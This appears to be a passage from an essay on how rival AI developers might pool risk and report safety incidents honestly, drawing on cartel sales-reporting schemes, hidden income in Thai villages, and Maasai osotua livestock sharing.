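From early 1991 to mid-1995, five companies that made about 60 percent of the world's citric acid divided the market by quota. Each company reported its monthly sales to an executive at one member, Hoffmann-La Roche, who passed the figures on to the others. Independent Swiss auditors checked the figures. A company that sold more than its quota one year had to buy citric acid the next year from those that had sold less than theirs. In November 1991, the members decided that Haarmann & Reimer had to buy 7,000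 tons from Archer Daniels Midland. Production stayed very close to the plan.

The five main producers of lysine, an additive in animal feed, used a similar system, and their agreement largely worked even though some of them cheated. The South Korean producer Cheil later told the Commission that it had given the others misleading figures. Ajinomoto, whose own employee compiled the monthly scorecards, hid 3,500 tons, nearly 5 percent of its global quota for 1992, from the cartel's auditors.

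The idea of compensation goes back at least to the International Steel Agreement of 1926, under which a country's producers paid 4 dollars into a common fund for each ton above quota and received 2 dollars for each ton below it.

Harrington and Skrzypacz built a model to explain why members would report honestly when a higher figure cost them money. It has four steps:

1. Each firm sets its price and learns its own sales.
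2. All firms report their sales at the same time.
3. Each pays a fee for every unit it reports, which the others share equally. With three firms and a fee of $20, a firm that takes a sale from a rival pays $20 and also misses the $10 it would have received if the rival had made the sale. It therefore has little reason to undercut the agreed price.
4. The lower the total of all reports, the more likely the cartel is to break up.

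The last step discourages firms from hiding sales. Customers need roughly the same total every month, so missing tons make the total look suspiciously low. The method works if the firms are patient and demand is steady enough. In the simplest version of the model, with *n* firms, the steadiness condition is

average total / (highest possible total − average total) > *n* − 1.

If low totals often happened by chance, the cartel would break up so often that its members would have little to lose.

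A pool could try this with near misses, although safety incidents are only loosely comparable to sales. Suppose its members together average 100 near misses a year and never have more than 130. The left side of the condition is then 100 / 30, or about 3.3, so the condition holds for up to four members. If they average two serious incidents a year and sometimes have as many as six, the left side is 0.5 and the condition fails even for two members, because a year with no reported serious incidents is too ordinary to arouse suspicion. The method might therefore help partners keep each other honest about frequent small events, but not about rare large ones.

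Harrington and Skrzypacz also point out that a firm can prove it made a sale by showing an invoice but cannot prove that it made no others. An AI developer has the same difficulty proving that its log is complete.

These cases are encouraging because the cartels, like frontier developers, were a handful of large rivals that did not trust each other. But a ton of citric acid is easier to define and count than a hidden risk, and a missing ton costs a partner only a little money. The cases also cover only cartels that authorities caught, which may differ from those that fell apart early or were never discovered. Levenstein and Suslow note in *Cartel bargaining and monitoring* that cartels communicate to agree on terms and keep out newcomers as well as to enforce the agreement. AI companies could use a reporting channel for the same purposes.

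### Hidden income in Thai villages

In villages in poor countries, neighbors often help with gifts and easy loans when a harvest fails or somebody falls ill, but they rarely cover the whole loss. This may be because of moral hazard, because households that have a good year can leave the arrangement instead of paying (which economists call *limited commitment*), or because households can hide their income.

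Kinnan (2011), in *Distinguishing barriers to insurance in Thai villages*, tried to tell these explanations apart using 84 months of data from 531 households in 16 villages. When a household's income changed by 10 percent, its spending per person changed by only about 0.8 percent, or 2.1 percent after a correction that used rainfall to reduce errors in the income figures. Village networks weakened the link between a household's income and its spending by roughly 40 to 60 percent.

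To identify the obstacle, Kinnan looked at how well the past predicts a household's spending. If the problem is moral hazard or limited commitment, last year's spending captures everything in the household's past that helps predict this year's. If the problem is hidden income, last year's income should also help predict this year's spending, even after accounting for last year's spending. This is because the village discourages false claims of hardship by helping a household that reports a bad year but promising it less in the future. A household in real trouble accepts this because it needs the money now, while one that is pretending doesn't find the trade worthwhile.

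Kinnan found this pattern. Among households that spent the same amount one year, those with 10 percent more income that year spent about 0.4 percent more the next. Livestock income, which is harder for neighbors to observe than crop income, also affected later spending differently, as the hidden-income explanation predicts. The published version, *Distinguishing Barriers to Insurance in Thai Villages* (Kinnan 2022), likewise rejects moral hazard and limited commitment as explanations.

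The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed households hiding money, and errors in the spending data could produce a similar pattern, though the result held after Kinnan tried several corrections. The study suggests that hidden information can limit sharing even among neighbors who see each other daily, but that a good deal of sharing continues anyway. Villagers, however, have small, frequent losses and therefore many chances to test each other's honesty, while a frontier developer might make one enormous claim in 20 years.

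Having to share can give people a reason to hide what they have. Jakiela and Ozier (2015), in *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?*, ran an experiment in rural Kenya that varied whether others could see participants' investment returns. Women chose investments that hid how much money they had started with, even though this lowered their expected earnings. The effect was largest among women whose relatives were present. Similarly, a developer that had to lend spare chips to any partner in trouble might try to look short of chips.

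Better design may recover some of the gains lost when partners hide information. In *Digital Safety Nets*, Karaivanov, Mojon and colleagues (2026) calculated large gains for groups including Thai households and Spanish firms from digital insurance schemes designed to account for private information and limited commitment. These gains are estimates from economic models, not results from operating schemes.

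### Maasai herders and a laboratory game

The Maasai, herders in East Africa, have a form of mutual help called *osotua* ("umbilical cord"), in which partners keep no accounts and gifts create no debt. Partners may ask for livestock only when they are in need, and they give whenever they can do so without endangering their own herd. The Maasai also make ordinary loans, called *esile*, which the borrower must repay.

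Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation in an Uncertain World*, compared the two systems in a computer simulation. Two herders each started with 70 animals, needed at least 64 to support a family, and sometimes lost animals to drought or disease. Herds lasted longest when both herders gave according to need, and both systems beat no exchange at all. The percentages of herds that survived 50 years were:

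| First herder's rule | Second herder's rule | First herd survives | Second herd survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Need | 30% | 30% |
| Need | Debt | 23% | 29.5% |
| Debt | Debt | 25% | 25% |

The better outcome is fragile, as the first two rows show. A herder whose partner gives according to need loses only half a percentage point by switching to debt-based giving, while the partner loses seven. Neither system consistently beat no exchange unless herders helped at least 80 percent of the times they could.

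Cheating in an osotua relationship means asking without need or refusing when able to give. Maasai herders have little chance to do either, because everyone can see their cattle. A herder could hide wealth by placing animals in someone else's herd, but among 183 Mukogodo Maasai, the correlation between the number of animals a herder kept and the number he owned was 0.98. Aktipis and colleagues expect cheating to be a larger problem where people can hide their resources. AI developers can hide theirs, so the simulation leaves out the problem their pool would have to solve. It also assumes that the two herds suffer losses independently, but losses would not be independent among developers with a shared flaw.

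The simulation does suggest a role for need-based help in narrow cases where partners can check the need. If a fire closes one developer's data center, the others can see that it needs computing power, and nobody can predict who will need it next. Lending capacity without bargaining over repayment might then benefit them all. It is much harder to check a company's claim that it needs help because of a secret break-in.

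Since each herder does best by matching a generous partner, each also needs to know which rule the other is following. *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game* (Cronk, Aktipis and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 198 students at Rutgers University. Anonymous pairs managed stocks of a resource that grew, shrank and suffered random shocks over four rounds of 20 periods. They earned money by harvesting and could ask each other for help. Before playing, some pairs read about osotua or about ranchers in Nevada who share hay, while a control group read nothing.

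Players who had read either text gave more and agreed to more requests. Both effects were moderate, at about 0.6 standard deviations. These players were also more willing to give again before their partner had repaid them, but they did not survive longer. More than half of the players in both groups survived all 80 periods, so the game may have been too easy to show a difference.

The experiment suggests that partners who start with a shared idea of the rules will help each other more readily. A pool of AI developers could easily try to start this way. But the players could see each other's resources throughout, so nobody could fake need or conceal wealth. They also had no shareholders or trade secrets, and earned one dollar for every 15 units they harvested.
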